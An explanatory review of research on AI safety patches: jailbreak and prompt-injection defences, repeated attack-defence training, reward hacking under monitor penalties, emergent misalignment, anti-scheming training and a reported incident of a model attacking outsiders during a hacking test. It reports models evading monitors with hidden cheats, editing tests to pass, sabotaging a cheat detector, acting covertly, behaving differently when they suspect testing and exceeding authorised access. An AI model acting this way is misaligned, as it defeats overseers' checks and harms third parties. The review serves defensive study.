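| Threat, in order of patching | Original classifier | Just before its own patch | Just after its own patch | After all six patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 | 96 |
| Misinformation about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 | 99 |
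| Misinformation about physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 | 98 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84 | 87 | 98 | 98 |
| Jailbreaks in mathematical notation | 58 | 69 | 97 | 97 |

Patches for earlier threats raised the classifier's scores on later threats by only 3 to 11 points. A threat's own patch then added 11 to 74 points. Coverage was broader within a jailbreak technique. After all six patches, the classifier also scored between 92 and 97 on attacks that were reproduced from academic papers and not used in its training.

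The earlier fixes also lasted. For each version, Ming and colleagues started from the same base model and trained it on examples of every threat so far. They released a version only if no earlier threat's score had fallen by more than five points. This guards against the cycling that can occur when a developer trains only against the latest attack. Scores on five of six general safety benchmarks also ended slightly higher than they began.

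Some patches made the classifier less restrictive. The original version blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests, apparently because it treated the style itself as suspicious. The role-play patch included harmless examples in the same style, and that rate fell to 1.7%.

Sangfor's system closed 14 of the 15 threats that arose in those two months. The company passed the other, an attack in a language with little training data, to its human experts. New threats kept arriving despite the patches, but they did not take longer to fix. The first and fifth of the six patches took about 24 hours each, and the others took about 16. These times should have risen if each patch left behind failures that were harder to fix, but six patches in two months are too few to reveal a slow trend.

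### Protection against other types of attack

In two studies from late 2026, defences protected much better against unfamiliar attacks than Sangfor's early versions did. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that rejected 96.6% of attacks on average after training on three kinds of harmful request: plain ones, jailbreaks written by people and jailbreaks produced by an automated search. Training on plain harmful requests alone gave 96.4%, and training on either type of jailbreak alone gave 97% to 98%. The defence probably learned to recognise the underlying harmful request, so the disguise made little difference. It let through 97% to 98.5% of ordinary harmless requests, but wrongly refused 10% to 11% of requests in a separate test of overcautious refusals.

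*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers attempts to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The researchers trained a detector on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth. Across all four splits, it caught an average of 99.98% of attacks without blocking any harmless requests. However, the task is narrow and every attack has the same goal, which probably makes a new family easier to recognise.

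Protection carried over poorly in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026). Text-scoring models rate text, for example on how well a web page answers a search query or how good a chatbot's reply is. Attackers try to get an undeserved score by changing a text's words or inserting new content.

Tamber and colleagues trained models against one of two types of attack, inserting content or altering words, and tested them against both. One of the models reorders search results. Training it against inserted content cut the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 0.2%, but made attacks that alter words slightly easier. Attacks using simple edits needed 112 steps on average, down from 122. Training it against simple edits instead raised the average to 270 steps, while the success rate of inserted sentences rose slightly,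 from 21.1% to 23%.

The pattern did not hold in models that rate chatbot replies, where training against inserted content also made simple edits harder, raising the average number of steps needed from 98 to 163. Training against several types of attack at once gave the broadest protection. In the model that reorders search results, it cut the success rate of inserted sentences to 0.3% and raised the number of steps needed for simple edits to 273, with no loss of search quality.

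Unlike Peng and colleagues, this team let the word-altering attacks spend up to 512 steps searching the trained model itself for weaknesses. After the combined training, 81% of the attacks using simple edits succeeded, compared with 94% before. The training more than doubled the work an attack required but stopped relatively few persistent attackers. Testing with far fewer steps would have made the same defence look much stronger.

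In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) found similar limits when the attacker can retrain the model. They studied language models that have learned a fact but affirm a falsehood under pressure, such as an instruction to keep the user happy. In one model, a first patch cut the share of test questions that drew such answers from 71% to about 1%. Ten training steps on deceptive examples raised it to 65%.

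The researchers then hardened the patch by simulating this attack during training. After the same ten steps, the rate was only 4%. But it rose to 86% after 25 steps, and to 73% after ten steps when each adjustment was three times as large as in the simulation. In a second model, the rate was only 24% after 25 steps, but larger adjustments still raised it to about 50%. Tang and Khanna conclude that hardening protects against attacks close to the simulated ones, but not against attacks in general.

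Hardening also made both models follow fewer harmless developer instructions. The first model followed 71% of them, compared with 89% for an unhardened version trained on the same examples. In the second model, the figure fell from 64% to 45%.

This carry-over resembles cross-resistance in biology, where bacteria that resist one treatment also resist another. Cross-resistance harms the patient because it protects the bacteria, but in these experiments more carry-over is better for the developer because it protects the AI system.

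The AI counterpart of cross-resistance would be a jailbreak that beats one safeguard after attackers revised it to beat a different one. These studies did not test for that. When a patch's protection doesn't carry over to another weakness and attackers turn to that weakness instead, the result is displacement. The small increases in vulnerability that Tamber and colleagues found are regressions, which, like displacement, do not show escalation.

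### Why a small failure rate matters

Even a patch that covers most of an attack family leaves some attempts that succeed, and attackers can try many times. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and more than 99% in 500. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts, roughly the figure Anthropic reported for its Fable 5 fix, may therefore do little against someone who can automate them.

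In Peng and colleagues' experiment, generating variants cut average attack success from 12% to 1.3%. By the same formula, the patch raised the number of tries an attacker needs for an even chance of success from about six to about 53. A program can easily make 53 tries, but that may be too many for a person who writes each attempt by hand and loses their account after a few blocked requests.

### When tries are not independent

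Repeating the same request may gain an attacker nothing, since a safety classifier with fixed weights will usually return the same result each time. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. The formula can also be misleading when some requests are much harder to unlock than others.

Suppose the bookshop's assistant reveals endings in 1% of attempts on average, but half the novels have a 2% rate and the other half never give way. After 100 tries on each novel, customers will have extracted about 43% of the endings, compared with 63% if every novel had a 1% rate. They will never extract more than half. In general, the expected share of requests that attackers unlock is

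1 − E[(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>]

where E means the average over all requests, each with its own p. This is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average rate.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) show in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that, over a very large number of tries, the safest requests determine how fast the share of requests that still resist shrinks. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, the share shrinks slowly, as an inverse power of the number of tries. For example, if it is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, an attacker needs 100 times as many tries to reduce it tenfold. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of failing, the share eventually shrinks exponentially, so each additional batch of tries removes at least a fixed fraction of what is left.

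Halder and colleagues found the slow pattern when they sampled models repeatedly without an attack, and the fast one when they used strong attacks on weaker models. A stronger model showed the slow pattern even under attack. Any finite test set has a hardest request, and if attackers can unlock it at all, enough tries will unlock the whole set. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) defines a test set's "resolution budget" as one divided by the chance of unlocking its hardest request in a single try. If that chance is one in 1,000, the budget is 1,000 tries, and results far beyond that depend mainly on that one request. Developers should therefore be cautious about using either curve to predict success far beyond the number of tries they have tested.

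Short tests can also make a system look safer than it is. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried each of 159 harmful requests 100 times and used the results to predict success over 1,000 tries. In one case, the simplest method predicted that 77% of the requests would succeed at least once, but the true figure was 93%. That method assumes that a request that failed all 100 times will never succeed, but a request with a 1% success rate would fail 100 times in a row 37% of the time.

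Feng and colleagues did better by estimating how success rates varied across requests, which cut the average prediction error from 12 percentage points to 1.7. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. One attack was less successful than another on the first try but more successful by the fifteenth.

The same can happen when developers compare patches. Suppose one patch leaves the ending of every novel in the bookshop with a 1% chance of being revealed per try, while another protects 98% of the endings completely and leaves the rest with a 50% chance. Both patches have an average attack success rate of 1%. But after 1,000 tries per novel, customers will have extracted almost every ending under the first patch and only 2% under the second.

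## Experiments with repeated rounds of attack and defence

Most of the experiments on single patches used attacks that the researchers had fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead revised their attacks to beat each of 12 published defences. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero. The earlier evaluations had mostly used fixed attacks, or weak searches that took no account of the defence, so their low success rates were little evidence of how the defences would perform against new attacks.

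Even modest revisions can help attacks get past defences. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote by hand 48 prompt injections from a standard test for AI agents, making them less conspicuous but keeping the same goals. Their success rate rose from 6% to 21% against one defence, from 15% to 33% against another and from 8% to 54% against a third.

These results show that the defences were weaker than they had looked. They don't show that the defences led to stronger attacks, which researchers can test only by letting both attacks and defences change over several rounds.

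### Two rounds of jailbreaks and patches

In a typical experiment, one language model (the attacker) writes jailbreaks against another (the defender), and an automated judge decides which ones worked. The researchers train the attacker on its successes, then freeze it and train the defender to refuse the successful attacks. In the next round, the attacker attacks the patched defender.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, ran two rounds of attack and defence. Their attacker was a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, which started from strategies in ten research papers on jailbreaks. The defender was a model that other researchers had already hardened. To measure progress, they gave the attacker eight attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests that it had not trained on, and counted a request as unlocked if any attempt worked.

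| Stage | Requests unlocked |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 55% |
| After the attacker's first training | 73% |
| After the first patch | 4% |
| After the attacker's second training | 9% |
| After the second patch | 7% |

The first patch produced nearly all of the improvement. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that patch cut the chance from about 15% to 0.5% per attempt. After further training, the attacker succeeded on five more of the 100 requests, and the second patch then lowered its total by two. Chance could explain changes that small, so the results fit a levelling off in the attacker's success better than a rebound or a continued fall.

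The types of successful attack also changed. Role-play fell from about a quarter of successful attacks in the first round to less than 5% in the second, when technical language and indirect questions became the most common types. This is consistent with displacement, although the attacker could also have been developing new methods.

The patches gave uneven protection against attacks from outside the ten papers. One published method succeeded every time against the original defender, 96% of the time after the first patch and 38% of the time after the second. A developer who looked only at the main results would have thought the first patch was almost sufficient.

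### Longer runs and larger models

Yang and colleagues ran ten rounds of attack and defence on prompt injection, using an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model. Their attacker was a search program that had a larger model propose injections and spent more effort on the kinds that still worked. Its success rate fell unevenly from 29.4% in the first round to 3.2% in the tenth.

For comparison, they trained the same defender against a fixed set of attacks. The attacks' success rate then fell much faster, from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero. But on the standard test this defender let through 9.7% of attacks, compared with 4.2% for the one trained against a changing attacker. The defender had learned all it could from the fixed set while it was still vulnerable to other attacks.

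The ten-round decline looks like depletion, but the experiment was unlikely to show a late comeback by the attacker, because the researchers would end training early if the attacker's success rate stayed below 5% for five rounds in a row. The finished defender also did worse on two tests in which the attacks adapt to the defence they face. It let through 8.1% of attacks on one and 12.4% on the other, about two and three times its rate on the standard test.

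OpenAI has used the method on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built from GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained the attacker with roughly as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

In smaller runs of the same method, attack success repeatedly rose and fell. The attacker would find an approach that worked, the defender would learn to stop it, and the attacker would move on to another. The early attacks were simple, and stronger, more complex ones appeared only later in training. The defenders' resistance to attacks outside the training data still rose fairly steadily.

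OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In an exercise with unfamiliar tasks and goals, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, and its success rate had fallen with each new model since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 did less well on the hardest attacks that OpenAI had kept out of its training, resisting between just over half and 89% of them, depending on the test set.

### Moving attackers on to other weaknesses

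An attacker that trains against a fixed target tends to find one or two kinds of request that work and then repeat them. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) used patches to counter this. After each round, they retrained the target to refuse every attack found so far, then reset the attacker to its original state and let it search again. They ran five rounds with an attacker of 1.5 billion weights and targets of up to 7 billion.

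Because of the reset, the attacker starts the fifth round with no more skill than it had in the first. Any attack that then succeeds must exploit a weakness that the earlier patches left open or created.

The researchers compared this with an otherwise similar attacker that made the same number of queries to a target that never changed. They trained one defence on each attacker's discoveries, then tested each defence against the other attacker's discoveries. Attacks found on the changing target beat the defence trained on fixed-target attacks 31.28% of the time, while attacks found on the fixed target beat the defence trained on changing-target attacks only 0.07% of the time. Staff at the bookshop would see the same effect if they blocked each trick as soon as they found it, because they would then have to look for different ones.

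In this experiment, the patches pushed the attacker towards new attacks, which helped the developer because each new attack became training data. The variety of attacks stopped growing after about five rounds. This is consistent with weaknesses running out, but only those that a very small attacker can find.

After training on the attacks from all five rounds, the targets blocked 99.7% of attacks from all the methods in the comparison, up from about 40% without safety training. Nine other models, the largest with 70 billion weights, blocked between 97% and 99% of attacks after training on the attacks found on the smallest target.

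In *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of attack and defence on two models that read both images and text. Their system, CEMMA, keeps the images fixed and changes the accompanying text. A program rewords successful attacks, combines features of different ones and discards those that fail. The defender then trains on a growing archive of successful attacks.

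The main results compare models trained over repeated rounds with models trained once on a fixed set of attacks. For the stronger model, training once was enough to reduce attack success to zero in all three attack families used in training. The repeated rounds helped more with unfamiliar material. On a separate collection of unsafe conversations, the stronger model's attack success rate fell from 17.9% to 13.2% after training once and to 5.1% after three rounds. For an older, weaker model, the rate on the same collection fell from 66.7% to 39.5% after training once and to 34.2% after three rounds.

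These comparisons don't show whether success was still falling when the experiment ended. Some of the tests also appear to have been tiny, since rates such as 90.9%, 92.3% and 88.9% match 10 successes in 11 attempts, 12 in 13 and 8 in 9.

### Do patches make attackers better?

Attackers also improve when nobody patches anything. When Yang and colleagues froze the defender and let only the attacker learn, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. Shi and colleagues tried the same with a fixed commercial model, and their best attacker's success rate rose from 39% to a peak of 79% within five generations of attacks.

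The two-round jailbreak experiment allows a rough comparison of an attacker's gains before and after a patch. Wang and colleagues tested each version of their attacker on a second hardened model that was not used in training. The original attacker unlocked 39% of requests. This rose to 57% after training on the unpatched defender, and to 60% after more training on the patched defender. Most of the gain came before the first patch, and the last three points could be chance. The later gain may have been small because the attacker learned from its successes, and the patched defender allowed it few new ones.

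Patches may have more effect on how widely attacks work. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a defender that never changed became better against that defender but did worse against others, and were more likely to repeat one strategy. Attackers trained against changing defenders were more versatile. The researchers mention this comparison without publishing its figures, but it agrees with what Yun and colleagues found when they patched their target between rounds. Of the results from these experiments, this comparison comes closest to showing that fixes lead to harder attacks.

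Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, found something like cross-resistance among attackers. They trained four attackers and four safety classifiers together, periodically replacing the weakest on each side with an altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. During training, the attackers' success rate against an outside classifier, WildGuard, rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. Their own classifier let through 9.3% of the same attacks. The researchers did not compare these attackers with similar ones trained against an unchanging classifier, so the rise may have come from practice alone.

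The classifier had 7 billion weights and screened requests to a separate model, whose weights the researchers left unchanged. On a fixed test of 1,725 items, attacks succeeded 36.0% of the time without a classifier, 9.2% with a classifier trained conventionally on fixed data, and 4.6% with the one trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence. Much of the drop therefore did not depend on the repeated rounds, though they roughly halved the remaining attack success. The fixed test doesn't measure how the classifier would do against someone who revised each attack to beat it.

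### Tests that cross the rounds

Pahwa and colleagues ran a time-shift test in software security rather than on jailbreaks. The attackers changed a program in ways that completed a task but hid a known type of security flaw, and the defenders reviewed the changes. A change counted only if a test program could exploit the flaw.

Over 1,000 training steps, the attackers' success rate against the current reviewers stayed close to 14%, even though both sides were improving, as in an arms race. When the researchers paired saved versions from different points in training, later reviewers caught more of the early attackers' changes, and later attackers got more changes past the early reviewers. Against the initial reviewers, the attackers' success rate rose from 19% to 37%.

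Some attackers also did better or worse against particular reviewers than the general skill of the two sides would predict, which may be a sign of specialisation. Specialisation can lead to cycling, but with only 120 attempts per pairing, the results are too noisy to show whether cycling took place.

Wallace and colleagues paired prompt-injection attackers and defenders from different rounds and found that later attackers almost always did better against every version of the defender. They also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on older GPT-5 models, where the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often. Most of these attacks therefore probably exploit weaknesses that the older models already had, and later models no longer have some of them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the patches, because successive GPT models differ in many other ways.

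These results make regression an unlikely explanation for most of the new attacks, given the predictions set out earlier. Displacement alone doesn't explain the results, because later attacks were stronger than earlier ones even against the same defender. It remains unclear whether the patches caused that increase in strength.

Answering this question would require comparing attackers that face patches with similar attackers that don't, and testing both groups on the original defender at the end. Yang and colleagues report a 66.2% success rate for their attacker against a defender that never changed, but they don't report how well their ten-round attacker does against that same defender. Wang and colleagues tested their final jailbreak attacker on the two patched defenders and the outside model, but not on the original defender.

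### Old attacks and harmless requests

Old attacks did not start working again in the two-round experiment. One attack based on computer code succeeded 68.5% of the time against the original defender. Its success rate fell to zero after the first patch and stayed there after the second. The other five known attacks that Wang and colleagues tested also ended at zero.

The experiment's design helps to explain this. For the second patch, the researchers went back to the original model and trained it on all the successful attacks collected so far, much as Ming and colleagues did with Sangfor's classifier. Yun and colleagues and Shi and colleagues also kept the attacks from earlier rounds. These experiments therefore show what happens when a developer keeps its old tests and training data, not how often old failures would return if it trained only on the latest attacks.

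The effects on harmless use were mostly small, although each team measured something different.

| Experiment | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average score on tests of general ability | 56.2% | 56.3% |
| Yun and colleagues | Score on a broad knowledge test | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | Safe conversations refused | 2.5% | 0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Ordinary agent tasks completed | 63.2% | 77.9% |
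| Pahwa and colleagues | Safe requests refused | 2.1% | 3.8% |

The average in the first row stayed steady, but some scores fell. The defender's score dropped from 75% to 68% on school mathematics problems and from 60% to 54% on following instructions. Gains elsewhere, including on one of two programming tests, made up for these losses.

Scores on five other ability tests also changed little in Yun and colleagues' experiments. But such tests don't measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is a risk when its safety training consists of refusals.

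Shi and colleagues' figure of zero is probably optimistic, because the safe conversations in their test came from the same collection as those in the training data. Their comparison with a quicker fix, placing a defensive instruction before each conversation, may be more informative. With that instruction, the original model refused 20% of safe conversations, a model trained once on fixed attacks refused 40%, and the model that had gone through three rounds refused 7.5%.

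The agent probably improved at ordinary tasks partly because Yang and colleagues trained it on similar tasks and rewarded progress. When they removed that reward, the agent completed only 57.4% of ordinary tasks, fewer than before it had any defence. It had learned to avoid attacks partly by giving up on the user's work. Whether repeated patching harms ordinary users therefore depends on what the developer rewards as well as on the number of patches.

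### Known methods, automated judges and few rounds

All of these attackers had help from people or started from methods people already knew. Wang and colleagues drew on published papers, Shi and colleagues on published test sets, and Yang and colleagues on 20 patterns they wrote by hand. In the software experiment, Pahwa and colleagues told the attackers which type of flaw to insert and where, so the attackers could learn only how to hide it better.

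Attackers can produce many new jailbreaks from a limited set of known methods. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, attackers that only reworded existing jailbreaks soon stopped improving, while those that also combined features from different attack families improved further. *RedDarwin* (2026) likewise found that recombining known methods yields effective new ones. Blocking each known method separately would therefore still leave attackers able to create new ones, unless the patches also cover combinations of those methods.

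Real attackers may also put in more effort. A full run of Yang and colleagues' experiment used around 2,000 calls to the model that proposed attacks and cost about $20. A low success rate after ten rounds shows that the defender could withstand a cheap automated attacker, but a well-funded group could search for much longer.

The defenders in these experiments could train on every attack that the judge marked as successful. Companies lack this advantage because attackers have no reason to report their successes, and developers may never see some of them. If the defenders had seen only a tenth of the successful attacks, the attack success rate might have fallen more slowly or levelled off at a higher value.

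The results also depend on the automated judges. Wang and colleagues scored one published attack with two of them. The original defender blocked most of the attempts when a language model scored them, but none when a fixed rule did. The reported fall in attack success from 100% to 38% is based on the fixed rule. Shi and colleagues used the same model to write attacks and to judge them, which could favour attacks that this model tends to count as successful. Pahwa and colleagues were more careful, using one judge for training and two others for the final test, which put attack success at 4.6% and 5.3%.

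Apart from OpenAI's models, the defenders were small, with between 1.5 billion and 9 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues suggest that a larger model may detect sooner that an agent has strayed from the user's task, but may also follow a plausible malicious instruction more faithfully.

Most of the experiments were also short. The jailbreak experiments with distinct rounds had two, three or five, and the prompt-injection experiment had ten. Pahwa and colleagues ran 1,000 steps, but each was a small training update, far less than a complete patch. Experiments this short could miss a late shift from an arms race to cycling, like the one in the sixty-round experiment with bacteria and phages.

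## Training experiments in which the model itself adapts to the fix

In the experiments described so far, a separate attacker searched for gaps in the defences. A fix can also fail without an attacker, because the training used to apply it makes some of the model's behaviours more common and others less common.

### How a penalty selects among behaviours

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection more than jailbreaking does, because nobody has to study a penalty or design a way past it. Training can reward only behaviours that occur, and those that score higher than the alternatives become more common, much as a resistant strain spreads if it leaves more descendants.

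Much of this research concerns reward hacking, or scoring well by cheating on the task. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a simple case. A model earns 1 point for correctly answering a question such as what colour a banana is. A deliberate flaw in the scoring adds 0.1 points for a word such as "actually" or "indeed". A monitor flags "actually" but never "indeed".

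Suppose the developer deducts 0.5 points from flagged answers, and each round of training doubles the odds of one answer over another for every 0.1 points by which it scores higher.

| Answer | Share at the start | Score without penalty | Share after ten rounds | Score with penalty | Share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A banana is yellow" | 90% | 1.0 | 1% | 1.0 | 8% |
| "A banana is actually yellow" | 9% | 1.1 | 89% | 0.6 | 0% |
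| "A banana is indeed yellow" | 1% | 1.1 | 10% | 1.1 | 92% |

The penalty eliminates the visible cheat, and the hidden one replaces it. Raising the penalty from 0.5 points to 5 would not help, because "indeed" would still outscore the plain answer. But if "indeed" lowered the score by 0.1 points instead of raising it, the same penalty would leave almost only plain answers. A penalty therefore favours good behaviour only when good behaviour outscores every cheat that the monitor misses.

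The penalty does not make "indeed" more rewarding. The odds of "indeed" against the plain answer double every round in both cases, and its share ends up larger only because its main competitor is gone. This is displacement, since the hidden cheat existed before the fix.

### Penalties on visible cheating

Ward and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a model with 8 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to write a solution and a copy of the test that checked it, and it earned full marks if the solution passed that copy. The monitor caught the model when it cheated by replacing the test with one that always passes, but not when it used the less conspicuous method of deleting one of the puzzle's rules from the test.

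Without a penalty, the model replaced the test in most of its answers. With a penalty, it never replaced the test but deleted the rule in about 26% of answers, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor might have concluded that the cheating had stopped. The model already deleted the rule in 1.6% of answers before reinforcement learning, so this too was displacement. The overall rate of cheating still fell. The researchers chose tasks and monitors for which penalties would fail, and did not measure how often penalties fail in practice.

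An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), found that penalising a model's visible reasoning about cheating can remove the reasoning without stopping the cheating.

Developers can also keep adding penalties as they find new cheats. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that does this during training. When the researchers trained a model for clinical counselling, some habits became much rarer after the system penalised them. Others persisted, so the list of penalties tended to grow. Some of these habits are hard to notice in a single reply. Asking several questions at once, for example, may be harmless in one counselling session but becomes a problem when the model does it in many situations.

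### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Rewarding one behaviour can also make unrewarded behaviours more common. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic showed how far this effect can extend.

The researchers started with a model that had completed its initial training on text, and used extra documents or instructions to teach it ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because they were vulnerable to those cheats. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also became misaligned, meaning it acted against its developers' intentions in situations unrelated to the training tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help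 build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool 12% of the time.

Other teams have found similar effects. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small reasoning model became more deceptive about its use of tools as it learned to cheat on programming tests, while a comparison model became less deceptive. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, and gave it hints about how to cheat. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to.

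### What ordinary safety training missed

MacDiarmid and colleagues next gave their cheating model ordinary safety training, which rewards the answers that people prefer, using chat-like prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes a series of actions.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same kind of gap with simpler training. They first trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on programming answers that contained security flaws, which is known to cause wider misbehaviour. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After this, the models could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled a programming task.

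Mixing good examples with the bad ones had a similar result. When a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples were flawed code, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code.

The safety training did not create these failures, so this is not escalation. Dubiński and colleagues note that such fixes often make misbehaviour less common even when they do not eliminate it. But the remaining failures are harder to find, because the usual tests no longer reveal them. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) had reported a related problem, in which adversarial training sometimes hid a deliberately planted behaviour instead of removing it.

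### Remedies that changed what the model learned

In the Anthropic study, more varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the model from cheating. A third remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers changed the description of the training task to say that cheating was acceptable there. The model still learned to cheat, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that misalignment fell by 75–90%.

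Suppose the manager of the bookshop asks an employee to test the lock on the rare-book cabinet. If the employee gets it open, they have learned how to defeat the lock, but not that stealing is normal. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the added instruction brings the model's existing behaviour closer to what the training examples show, so training has less to change. In a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the instructions that brought out the most bad behaviour before training tended to leave the least afterwards. Developers can therefore compare candidate instructions without doing a full training run.

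Results from other models are mixed. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models that learned to cheat under inoculation prompting behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Training on repaired versions of the tasks also prevented the problem. But they report that another replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that after inoculation prompting, an instruction similar to the one used in training can still trigger misbehaviour, even if it has the opposite meaning. This problem was smaller when the models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies train them.

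Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model before any reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The fix appeared to work when the researchers questioned the model about its beliefs, because it endorsed this view even under challenge. But the fix made the outcome worse. After the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents.

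Ward and colleagues instead add two small sets of weights to the model. When the monitor flags an answer, the score stays the same, but training changes only one of these sets, which the developer deletes after training. In the arithmetic experiment, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers during training but hardly cheated after the deletion.

The less conspicuous cheat never became common in that experiment, probably because the visible one already earned the maximum score. The method can fail if what the model learns from visible cheats has little in common with the hidden ones. It also sometimes reduces performance, because the deleted weights may hold useful skills.

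### Training against covert actions

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two OpenAI reasoning models directly against deception in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They targeted covert action, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task, such as when a model hides that it broke a rule. They taught the models written principles against covert action and trained them to reason about these principles before acting.

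They then tested the models in 26 kinds of situation that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The same training largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal the researchers had planted in it, but further red-teaming still found misbehaviour.

The models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be being tested for alignment. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that this awareness reduces covert actions and that its absence increases them. They could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

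Training can produce this problem in the same way as in the banana example. If the training tasks look like tests, a model that always avoids covert actions earns the same score as one that avoids them only during tests.

Suppose o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test, and training did not change its behaviour when it failed to recognise one. Greater awareness of being tested could then explain the whole fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% only if the number of tests that o3 failed to recognise had dropped by 97%. A smaller drop could still explain part of the fall.

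Researchers cannot settle the question by counting how often models mention being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats these mentions as a lower bound on awareness, because models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time, yet their actions don't clearly suggest they are unaware. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

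### Two readings of the newer Claude models

The same difficulty arose after a security incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project.

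In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case in a simulation for AISI. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run when all 16 were included. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, never continued the attack.

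The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which an attack on an outsider was possible but out of bounds.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
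| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |

One reading is that Anthropic's later training worked. The newer Claude models usually ruled out the attack in their reasoning because it was harmful or not allowed, while Mythos 5 more often stopped because it could not get the attack to work.

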